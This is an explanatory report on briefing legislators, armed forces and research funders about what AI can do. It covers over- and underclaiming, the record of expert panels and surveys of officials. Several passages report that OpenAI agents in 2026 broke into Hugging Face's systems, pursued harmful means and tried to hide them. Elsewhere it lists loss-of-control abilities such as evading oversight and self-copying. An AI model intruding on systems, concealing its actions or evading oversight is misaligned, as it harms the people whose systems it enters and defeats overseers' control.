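# Teaching legislators, the military and research funders what AI can and cannot do

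## Who needs to understand AI, and how they can misjudge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machine-based systems that do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing a letter or translating a contract. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, much of the public argument has been about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from very large datasets and can do many different tasks. By late 2025, at least 700 million people were using the leading general-purpose systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments initiated and more than 100 experts helped prepare.

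AI systems are hard to judge from outside because their abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call them. At the time of their review, a system that answered expert-level science questions might still miscount the objects in a picture. Someone who judges such a system by the first task they see it do will overestimate its other abilities if it does that task well and underestimate them if it does it badly. These errors matter most when they shape a law, a military purchase or a research programme.

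### What each audience decides, and what a mistake costs

Legislators write rules and set budgets. In 2024, lawmakers across a large majority of US states introduced hundreds of AI bills, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested. A law on the most powerful systems has to define them, and some current rules do so by covering models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, known as training compute. These rules assume that training determines how powerful a model is. Developers have since found that they can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken such thresholds. A major statute can take years to pass, and by then a model that its drafters wanted to cover may fall below the threshold.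 Bommasani and colleagues still consider thresholds necessary, if imperfect, and advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the measure itself as well as changing the number.

Armed forces buy AI systems, decide where to use them, and decide how far a soldier or an analyst may rely on them. They also share the rest of the national security establishment's concern about hacking. In 2026 the US government asked the AI company Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow time to assess the model, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #77* (2026), a newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Both requests depended on an estimate of what the models could do. Too high an estimate would have kept a useful tool from the people who defend networks,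 while too low an estimate would have given attackers the same tool on the day of release.

Trusting a system too much after buying it is a separate danger. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, and good test results encourage it. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. A headquarters that buys a system on test scores alone runs the same kind of risk.

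Research funders choose which problems scientists study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers many they could choose, from evaluating AI systems, and secure facilities for doing so, to the risk of losing control of AI. Funders' budgets are often small compared with private investment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offered seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects that protect societal systems, up to £4 million in total, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. A grant for the wrong question therefore uses up a significant share of the available money.

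Research funders can pay for work on the wrong question if they rely on studies of outdated models. For *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021), a language-technology researcher, took a random sample of ten papers on the limits of language models from a 2021 conference. None of the ten examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a model from autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied by much the same methods, scored 96%. A funder who relied on those ten papers might well have paid for research to fix a weakness that newer models no longer had.

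### The basic terms

A *capability* is something a system can do, including how well it does it and under what conditions. The claim "AI can hack a bank" is therefore incomplete without the name of the system, the tools it had, the help it got from people and its success rate.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. An experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe shows how this differs from ability. Researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It was able to reach the coin, but it had learned to pursue a location. A test of ability alone would have missed this. Similarly, a system may be able to attack a computer network even if it has never done so, and it may never do so.

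*Frontier models* are the most capable general AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes quickly. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the examples. A claim about "frontier AI" from that spring refers to those models and their contemporaries, and is of little use for judging GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public in July 2026.

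An *AI agent* is a model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. When an agent makes a mistake, people have less chance to step in, because it may already have deleted the file or sent the payment.

*Present harm* is damage that AI systems in use today cause or help to cause. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report from January 2025, counted fraud, nonconsensual sexual images, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations among the harms with established evidence. They described the evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-aided hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. But by February 2026, Bengio and colleagues named cybersecurity among the areas with robust evidence.

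*Loss of control* means AI systems act against human intentions in a way people cannot stop or reverse. The extreme case is takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three, which is why some find human extinction plausible and others dismiss it.

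Definitions of losing control of AI differ. In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel used one with a lower threshold, under which control is lost once people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel was writing about OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that summer. People eventually stopped that attack. Someone who hears that AI has "already escaped control" should ask which definition the speaker is using.

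### Too high, too low, or aimed at the wrong problem

Overclaiming means saying that AI can do more than the evidence shows. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their translation system had reached parity with professional human translators. Other researchers then showed that the experiment was unsuitably designed. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, uses this case to warn about hype, but adds that the claim looked much more reasonable by 2025. Anyone who still cites the rebuttal as a verdict on machine translation in general is making the opposite error of underestimating what AI can do.

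The opposite error is underclaiming, which means saying that AI can do less than the evidence shows, often by citing outdated systems. Bowman, who introduced the word in this sense, says it is often a reaction to hype. His best example begins in 2017, when two researchers, Jia and Liang, altered a standard reading test in ways that fooled many AI systems but not people. The best system they studied fell from 81 points out of 100 on the original test to 39 on the harder of two altered versions. The experiment was sound and a useful correction to the hype. By 2019, however, a newer model scored 89 on the original and 69 on the same altered version, so much of the weakness had gone. Later papers still cited the 2017 result without saying that it described older systems, and one that won an award used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

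Some underclaiming is deliberate. A person who worries about a biased hiring tool may stress that the tool does not really understand language, hoping that employers will drop it. Bowman argues that this can easily backfire. The employer sees every day that the tool does what the company wants, concludes that the critic is unreliable, and ignores the critic's accurate warning about bias. Bowman is reasoning about how people respond and offers no experiment on employers. Still, his argument fits the fact that the person who profits from such a tool is often not the person it harms.

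Teaching can also lead people to overestimate AI, because a speaker who wants to alarm a complacent audience will be tempted to list the most startling feats and leave out the failures. Sharoff observes that sellers of AI and people who warn of human extinction both tend to overclaim. That criticism is fair when a warning credits existing systems with powers they lack, but less fair when it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, because a forecast needs different evidence from a claim about current capabilities. The distinction matters to an armed force because a procurement officer who hears only that AI is dangerously powerful may reasonably conclude that it works and buy it.

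An official can also be right about what AI can do and still worry about the wrong problem. Consciousness is a common distraction, and it may have no bearing on the danger, even if a committee waits for signs of it before acting. Bengio and colleagues list abilities relevant to loss of control, such as evading oversight or making copies of itself, that concern only a system's actions and their effects, not its inner experience. The UN panel took a similar line on the Hugging Face attack. *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the agents pursued harmful means and tried to hide them, and that the experts read this as a sign that the agents lacked humanlike awareness, emotion and moral understanding.

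Bommasani and colleagues suggest checking AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what society already lives with from older technology such as search engines. They also insist on context, remarking that the safety of a knife is a different subject from the safety of a knife on a playground. Both points help with a mistake that careful briefers make. Some legislators who hear that a takeover is unlikely soon will conclude that AI needs no attention, although fraud with cloned voices is already happening. Those who hear only about fraud may never ask what an agent could do with access to a power grid.

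### The evidence dilemma

Officials who avoid all of these mistakes still have to decide when to act. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

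The wording has changed since the first edition. In 2025 the stated risk of acting early was that measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", that is, aimed at something that never happens. The 2026 glossary keeps that sense, but the introduction adds that early measures could be harmful. The 2025 text also warned that waiting might "even make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities suddenly jumped, while the 2026 summary refers more mildly to vulnerability.

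Part of the delay comes from the science, since researchers cannot yet fully explain why a model produces a given output, and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Developers also keep private much of what they know about the data they used and the problems they found in their own testing. In those cases, waiting will not help much, because the evidence already exists but officials have no access to it.

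Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that produce evidence: disclosure rules, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A legislature can adopt these before it knows how large the risks are. The researchers also reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, and point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The comparison is weak in one respect, because physicists understand very well what a nuclear weapon does, whereas experts do not even agree on which abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. The argument does establish that theory, simulation and the history of other industries are evidence, but it is harder to say how strong that evidence is for AI.

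Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how first choices persist long after their drawbacks become clear. A rule that companies have built their business around may be just as hard to remove. This weakens the argument that early action is always safer because a bad law can be repealed, whereas the loss of a civilisation would be permanent. The case for acting early is strongest where a measure is cheap, easy to undo, and informative even if the danger never comes.

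Governments disagree about international control of AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, more than 20 countries signed an open letter stating that AI must remain under human control and urging member states to explore an international institution to govern it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* records that President Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Both sides could consider the same events from that summer. They may disagree about the facts, about how to respond to them, or about both, and a briefing can only help with the facts.

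When preparing a briefing for these audiences, it makes sense to study earlier attempts first, because AI researchers have tried to correct public beliefs before and some of their statements have not held up. The next step is to find out what the audience believes, since warning against hype does harm if they already underestimate AI. The presenter then needs to test the claims about AI, treating claims about its abilities separately from claims about its escape from human control. The briefing comes last and has to fit the decision the audience faces, whether that is a clause in a bill, a contract for a system, or a call for research proposals.

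## How AI researchers have tried to correct beliefs since 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, has twice assembled a panel that tried to correct public beliefs about AI, in 2008–2009 and in 2024–2025. In the years between, smaller groups of researchers published reassurances and warnings. Most of these statements are now old enough to compare with what happened next.

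### The Asilomar panel of 2009

AAAI elected Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, as its president in 2007. Until then it had paid almost no attention to the social effects of AI research, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Horvitz thought researchers should examine even improbable disasters, in case they could do something in advance. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University recruited a panel, mostly of AI researchers, who talked by email and phone for several months. In February 2009 the panel met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

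Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported on the panel's three subgroups. The first dealt with the pace of AI and human control over it. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention back to shorter-term problems. Panel members still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

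In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman did not explain why scientists felt comfortable. The closest they came was to contrast AI in 2009 with genetics in 1975. The biologists had faced a sudden advance and had recently halted some of their own work, whereas AI showed "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that AI researchers found somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a fair reason for low concern only while it stays slow, and Horvitz and Selman did not add that faster progress should change the advice. They also gave no probability or time period for "low likelihood".

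David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, was less comfortable than its advice suggests. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports him saying in July 2009 that computers could out-think humans within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) quotes a newspaper report in which he called machines that design smarter machines inevitable and "incredibly dangerous". He told The New Yorker that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years, saying, "That feels like hubris to me." In the same article, Selman remembered the mood of the meeting as "it's not going to happen".

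The phrase "low likelihood" was vague enough to fit both men's views. A 3% chance of disaster within fifty years is low, but too high for anyone who claims to be 99% sure of safety. A legislator would respond very differently to a 3% chance than to no chance, and the published wording does not show which the panel meant.

The AAAI panel seems never to have published a final report. Horvitz and Selman called their August 2009 text an interim report and wrote that the final one was still to come. They reprinted it in a book three years later, still as an interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2012, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*). AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' report and the slides of a briefing. It also lists a subgroup on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, but Horvitz and Selman describe the second subgroup as one on shorter-term challenges and give no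 estimates of timing. The public therefore received the panel's conclusion without the analysis that AAAI had commissioned.

The second subgroup's warning about malicious use has held up much better. Its members thought that criminals or hostile governments might attack with malware that could learn, draw on more and more sources of information about people, and study a target for a long time before acting in secret. Horvitz and Selman said they knew of no such attack, but they still recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". AAAI's second panel could cite romance scams in which AI changes the scammer's face during a call with the victim (AAAI, 2025).

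The third subgroup, on law and ethics, asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something harmful that nobody foresaw. It also discussed machines that appear to care about their users but feel nothing. Sixteen years later, AAAI's second panel asked whether AI systems aimed at children should be reviewed for psychological harm, and cited a lawsuit by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. A research funder in 2009 could have acted on either of these subgroups' concerns without first deciding how intelligent machines would become.

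### Near-term risks and the insurance argument, 2015

By 2015 several famous people had said publicly that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Thomas Dietterich and Horvitz, who had both been at Asilomar, responded in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), published in the magazine Communications of the ACM. This time they gave a reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, arguing that it conflicts with what researchers know about computational complexity, the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems the number grows so quickly that even a far better computer helps little.

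Other researchers can examine a reason like that, which is an improvement on 2009. As an argument about takeover, though, it has a gap. Complexity limits also apply to human brains, so they do not show how far an AI system might exceed human ability before reaching those limits. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had studied the possibility in depth with formal methods, and that systems which redesign themselves might still make "significant jumps in competencies".

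They urged their colleagues to concentrate on five classes of nearer risk:

- Bugs, including the failure of a learned system in a situation that its developers did not foresee.
- Cyberattacks on AI systems, for example by someone who tampers with the training data.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system follows an instruction too literally. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour.
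- Shared autonomy, where control passes between a person and a machine. Misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots have contributed to airline accidents.
- Effects on jobs, wages and the distribution of wealth.

This list has held up well. AAAI's second panel still described AI systems as targets for attackers who want to steal data or bias the answers. Dietterich and Horvitz also linked the near-term risks to the takeover debate by observing that many stories about uncontrollable superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. They added that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent. A legislator who accepts that can support research on control without taking a side on superintelligence.

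Dietterich and Horvitz also asked for deeper study of what might lead to "even temporary losses of control". The 2009 panel had spoken only of large-scale loss of control. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of event Dietterich and Horvitz wanted researchers to study in advance, but it did not refute the panel's forecast, because people stopped it.

In the same year, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) presented the proposals in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a continuation of the 2009 panel's work, but they reasoned differently. Some AI researchers aim to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and his co-authors argued that safety research is worth paying for if the chance that these researchers will succeed is more than negligible, the same basis on which people insure a house. An open letter based on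 the article collected nearly 7,000 signatures.

Russell and colleagues illustrated the danger of confident dismissal with Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is memorable but selective, since enthusiasts have also been wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced in 1957 that machines would reach human intelligence "in a visible future". The insurance argument does not need the anecdote. A briefer should explain that the argument supports a modest investment in research but does not by itself justify an expensive measure such as a ban.

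### Arguments over whether the danger is close, 2016–2017

Horvitz came to think that many of the questions from Asilomar could not be dealt with in a single meeting, as he explained in the *AI100 framing memo* (2016). He therefore founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a programme at Stanford University that commissions a report every few years. A panel of 17 people wrote the first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine that could sustain long-term goals and intentions by itself, or was likely to in the near future.

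That reason holds only as long as AI systems don't fit the description, and a reader in 2026 can compare current AI agents with it. How well they fit is debatable, since they mostly work on goals that people give them, but the debate is about something observable. The word "imminent" also limited the claim to the near future, although a hurried reader could easily miss that.

The same panel was cautious about distant dangers but too optimistic about self-driving cars, which were already being tested on roads. Its members expected that self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace". Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but most North Americans still drive themselves.

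Later in 2016, MIT Technology Review published two opposing articles about what experts believed. Oren Etzioni, another member of the Asilomar panel, had put one question to 193 AAAI fellows, who are senior researchers honoured by the society. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni (2016) published the results as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*.

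Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", though he was among the best-known people warning about the danger. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of superintelligence, had asked whether the effects of human-level AI would be good or bad. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

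Etzioni had a fair complaint about the earlier survey, because only 29 of its 170 respondents came from a list of the most-cited AI researchers. His own sample was better in that respect, but it could not support his title. His figures have held up so far on the question he asked, since the ten-year option ran out in September 2026 and few researchers would claim that superintelligence had arrived. Etzioni also described the answers "more than 25 years" and "never" together as beyond the foreseeable horizon, but a government planning power stations or warships looks more than 25 years ahead.

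Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the real danger comes from machines that are too dumb. The famous AI systems of the time were each excellent at one narrow task, such as a board game or a quiz, and had no ability outside it. People who saw a system perform well might trust it with something it could not do.

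Automation bias is still a problem, and a military buyer needs Bundy's warning as much now as in 2017. But he also argued that smart machines were not to be feared because AI systems were narrow, and general-purpose models have since weakened that premise. Their abilities are uneven, so the same model may be too capable in one respect and too unreliable in another. A briefer can therefore warn about both the danger Bundy described and the one he dismissed.

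### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about other aspects of AI could sign it and show how many experts took the worst risks seriously.

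After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, no legislator could reasonably claim that only science-fiction writers worried about extinction, as the 2009 panel had come close to suggesting. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament that September. But because it was so short, it gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. A committee could not work out from it which systems were dangerous or what would reduce the danger.

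Critics answered within days. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, and that the signatories had drawn attention away from those people. Other critics suspected that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound important and distracts from harm the products already cause.

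Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell discuss that suspicion in their chapter on ethics and safety for AAAI's 2025 report. They doubt that a company benefits from a story in which its technology ends humanity, but they accept that immediate harms deserve attention. Motives are weak evidence for or against a warning. Hinton had left Google shortly before signing, and a sales executive could repeat a true warning for bad reasons. The statement's more serious weakness is that it gave people who were not already convinced nothing to examine.

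### The AAAI panel of 2025

Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chose 24 experienced researchers for the second panel. Seven of them had sat on the first. The panel covered 17 topics, from reasoning to geopolitics, and wrote in non-technical language because Rossi wanted policy makers and funding agencies to read the report. The panel also surveyed the AAAI community and received 475 responses. About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

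The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who led the chapter on hype, argues in *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025) that generative AI is most people's first contact with AI and that they lack the means to judge what they hear about it. He attributes part of the problem to the word "AI" and borrows a comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who ask readers to imagine a language whose only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines is "vehicle". Almost any statement about "vehicles" in that language would be false for most of them.

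Hype can also waste the effort of people outside the field. Brooks describes social scientists who studied new occupations for truck drivers expected to lose their jobs to self-driving trucks. The trucks did not arrive when predicted. The study may still prove useful, but its timing depended on a forecast that somebody should have questioned.

Only about 171 people, 36% of the survey's respondents, answered the questions on this theme. Of these, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality. Brooks concludes that a strong majority thought the perception overblown. That is probably right, but the result doesn't establish it, because people who believed that the public underestimates AI would also have disagreed. Respondents were then asked how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumed that it was, and 74% chose the option that hype drives the direction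 of research.

The survey then offered five remedies.

| Proposed community initiative | Agree | Strongly agree | Total as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educate the public, press and investors about the variety of AI techniques | 45% | 42% | 87% |
| Fact-check claims about AI | 51% | 27% | 78% |
| Hold public debates and publish the recordings | 46% | 28% | 74% |
| Rate the maturity of AI for several tasks every year | 42% | 19% | 61% |
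| Keep a repository of predictions and check them regularly | 40% | 29% | 59% |

The last row gives a total of 59%, but its parts, 40% and 29%, add up to 69%. Either the total or one of the parts is wrong, so the 59% needs that caveat when quoted. Even at 69%, the repository would have had less support than fact-checking, debates or public education. It is the only one of the five designed to track the accuracy of forecasts, including those made by AI researchers.

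Brooks warns that respondents chose whether to answer this theme's questions, and people who are annoyed by hype have more reason to answer questions about it. The 79% amounts to about 135 people, or 28% of everyone who took the survey, and the opinions of those who did not answer are unknown. A briefing could accurately say, "Of about 171 AI researchers and students who chose to answer, 79% thought that public perception of AI did not match reality." Saying "79% of AI researchers say that AI is overhyped" would misstate both who answered and what they were asked.

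A panel of fact-checkers could easily expose a claim with no evidence behind it, but it would have more trouble with a claim that rests on a good test score, because researchers disagree about how much such a score proves. In the chapter on evaluation, 75% of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and 40% named the lack of suitable evaluation methods as the biggest obstacle.

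The survey's most widely reported result concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. It is hard to judge whether they were right, because researchers may disagree about whether a change such as longer computation on each question scales a current approach or is a new one. The result also gives no estimate of when AGI might arrive by some other route.

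Respondents' interests may also have influenced their answers. Most of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that AI would need symbolic techniques, meaning explicit facts and rules, for at least half of what it takes to reach human-level reasoning. Many AAAI researchers work on such techniques. In a submission to the US government, AAAI (2025) argued that funding for basic research should support many different approaches, and pointed out that neural networks were once underappreciated. The argument is good, but AAAI's members would benefit if funders accepted it, and funders can take that into account.

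Conitzer and Russell, in the same volume, differ from Brooks in emphasis, so his chapter should not be taken to represent the whole panel. They recall that AI researchers learned to avoid speculation after several "AI winters", when funding collapsed because promises had not come true, and that philosophers such as Bostrom took over the subject. Since then, they write, some futuristic ideas are no longer futuristic. Five years before they wrote, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system with a written instruction to answer as a wise and peaceful person might. They also list as an open research question what the early warning signs of AI escaping human control would be.

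A speaker could take a quotation from either chapter and truthfully attribute it to the AAAI panel. Panel members have since discussed the disagreements in public, which comes close to the third proposal in the survey. In December 2025 Holger Hoos, Horvitz and Russell appeared in a recorded discussion of AGI, published in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The following month, Smith's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) introduced a second recording, which featured Brooks, Dietterich, Peter Stone and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype. A committee with an hour to spare may find a recorded argument between named experts more useful than a percentage.

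### Writing a statement that can age

Experts have served audiences badly with both reassurance and alarm when they gave a conclusion without explaining their reasons or what would change it. The 2009 advice on "low likelihood" gave officials no signal to look again when AI began to improve quickly. After the 2023 statement, an official who sees no catastrophe within a few years may wrongly conclude that it was a false alarm.

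A few more sentences would fix this. Using reasons its members already had, the Asilomar panel could have written: "We think large-scale loss of control is unlikely in the next twenty years, because progress is slow and no program can substantially improve itself. If either of these changes, ask us again." A reader today would know to check both conditions before repeating the conclusion. Similarly, the 2023 signatories could have named the abilities that worried them most and the test results that would make them worry less. Some would probably have refused to sign the longer text, and their refusal would have shown legislators where the experts disagreed.

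A briefer who quotes an expert group should give the date, the exact question, the number of people who answered and their reason, and should check whether that reason still holds. The briefer should also ask who in the group disagreed. If the 2009 report had included a sentence about McAllester's doubts, readers would have known that the chair of the subgroup on control was not willing to promise them fifty safe years.

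## Measuring what an audience believes and how far it is from expert opinion

Before a briefer tries to close a gap in knowledge, someone has to show that the gap exists. That requires measuring what the audience believes and comparing it with a benchmark, such as the typical forecast of a panel of experts. Both the measurement and the benchmark are uncertain. If legislators expect AI to reach some ability in 2035 and experts expect it in 2030, the legislators may be behind the evidence, but the difference may also arise because the legislators surveyed were unusual, the experts were wrong, or the two groups understood the name of the ability differently.

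### What surveys of officials have measured

In December 2021, the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators to invite them to answer questions about AI policy. *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports that 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who answered, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% supported managing AI carefully. When they had to choose, 73% preferred the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the statement that its benefits are tremendous and its risks manageable.

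These percentages record attitudes. A legislator can favour careful management whether or not she thinks AI can draft a contract, and a proposal that 96% accept does little to distinguish members. The choice between two statements has no option for a member who thinks both that the benefits are tremendous and that the risks are serious.

The article appeared in 2026, but the few legislators it surveyed answered in the winter of 2021–2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Citing it as "a 2026 survey of legislators" would be misleading.

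The 129 respondents chose whether to reply, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about eight percentage points either way on the 65%, does not account for how they might differ from the people who ignored the email. About 84 offices favoured early regulation. Support among all 7,355 legislators could therefore be anywhere from about 1%, if everyone who did not reply opposed it, to over 99%, if they all favoured it. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the 98% who did not reply.

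Jacobson and her co-authors compared their sample with the full population of state legislators. It matched well on sex and chamber, but 65% of the sample was Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Correcting for party leaves the share concerned about social and ethical risks at 73%, because concern was almost as common among Republicans (70%) as among Democrats (76%). But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans favoured formal government regulation over softer forms of oversight. Weighting these figures by the sample's party split gives about 48% support, while the true split gives about 51%, so the correction alone could change whether a headline says "most legislators" want formal regulation. Interest in AI probably affected who replied, but no similar correction is possible because nobody knows how interested those who didn't reply were.

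YouGov polled British Members of Parliament (MPs) for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). It found that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. The second figure suggests that many MPs would welcome a briefing, but it does not show what they get wrong or whether the confident 23% know more than the rest. The poll is also out of date, because the general election of July 2024 replaced about half the House of Commons.

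Attitudes toward AI depend heavily on what it is used for. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that in YouGov's polling of just over 100 MPs, 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46% with AI that decides credit scores and insurance premiums. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of US local officials in which Horowitz and Kahn found support in both parties for using AI to plan for natural disasters. Officials asked about "AI" in general may each have a different system in mind, so a briefer preparing to speak to a committee on insurance should ask its members about AI in insurance.

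### What national security officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports more recent answers from 111 practitioners, a group that seldom takes part in surveys. They responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 87% of them serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and on the recommendation of other participants, and offered each respondent $150.

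A response rate of almost a third is far better than 2%, but the researchers chose whom to invite, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The results therefore describe officials who deal with AI, and a colonel who does not may think quite differently. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it can be built safely, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that supporters do not determine the think tank's conclusions, and acknowledge that their sample may include too many people interested in AI risk.

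The respondents' median estimate for when AI will have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Their median probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but few answers were close to that figure. The answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the middle half ran from 15% to 75%. A speaker who assumed that listeners put the chance at about one in three would misjudge most of them.

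Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what the national security community understands least well about AI, and many respondents answered that it underestimates the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to integrate into military equipment. These opinions are useful for deciding what to measure, though they don't measure what colleagues actually believe. An officer may expect too little of next year's models and too much of a system the army is about to install. On a single scale from "underestimates AI" to "overestimates AI", those two errors could cancel out and make him look well informed.

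People can also misstate survey results when they present them. In their foreword to the report, retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the think tank, write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. In fact, this was true of 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 people, who make up 31% of the whole sample. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, records a larger error at the launch event, where Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although half of them had given that outcome a probability of 33% or less.

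A questionnaire should offer "don't know" as an answer. When Gallup asked the American public how AI would affect several aspects of national security, such as the quality of intelligence analysis, between 20% and 32% said they did not know. Without that option, these respondents would have had to guess, and a briefer might have prepared arguments against opinions they did not hold.

### Expert forecasts and their record

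Test results and other evidence can be used to judge claims about the present. For claims about the future, the best available standard is usually a set of forecasts by people who study the subject. How each forecast defines the event it predicts matters as much as the date it gives.

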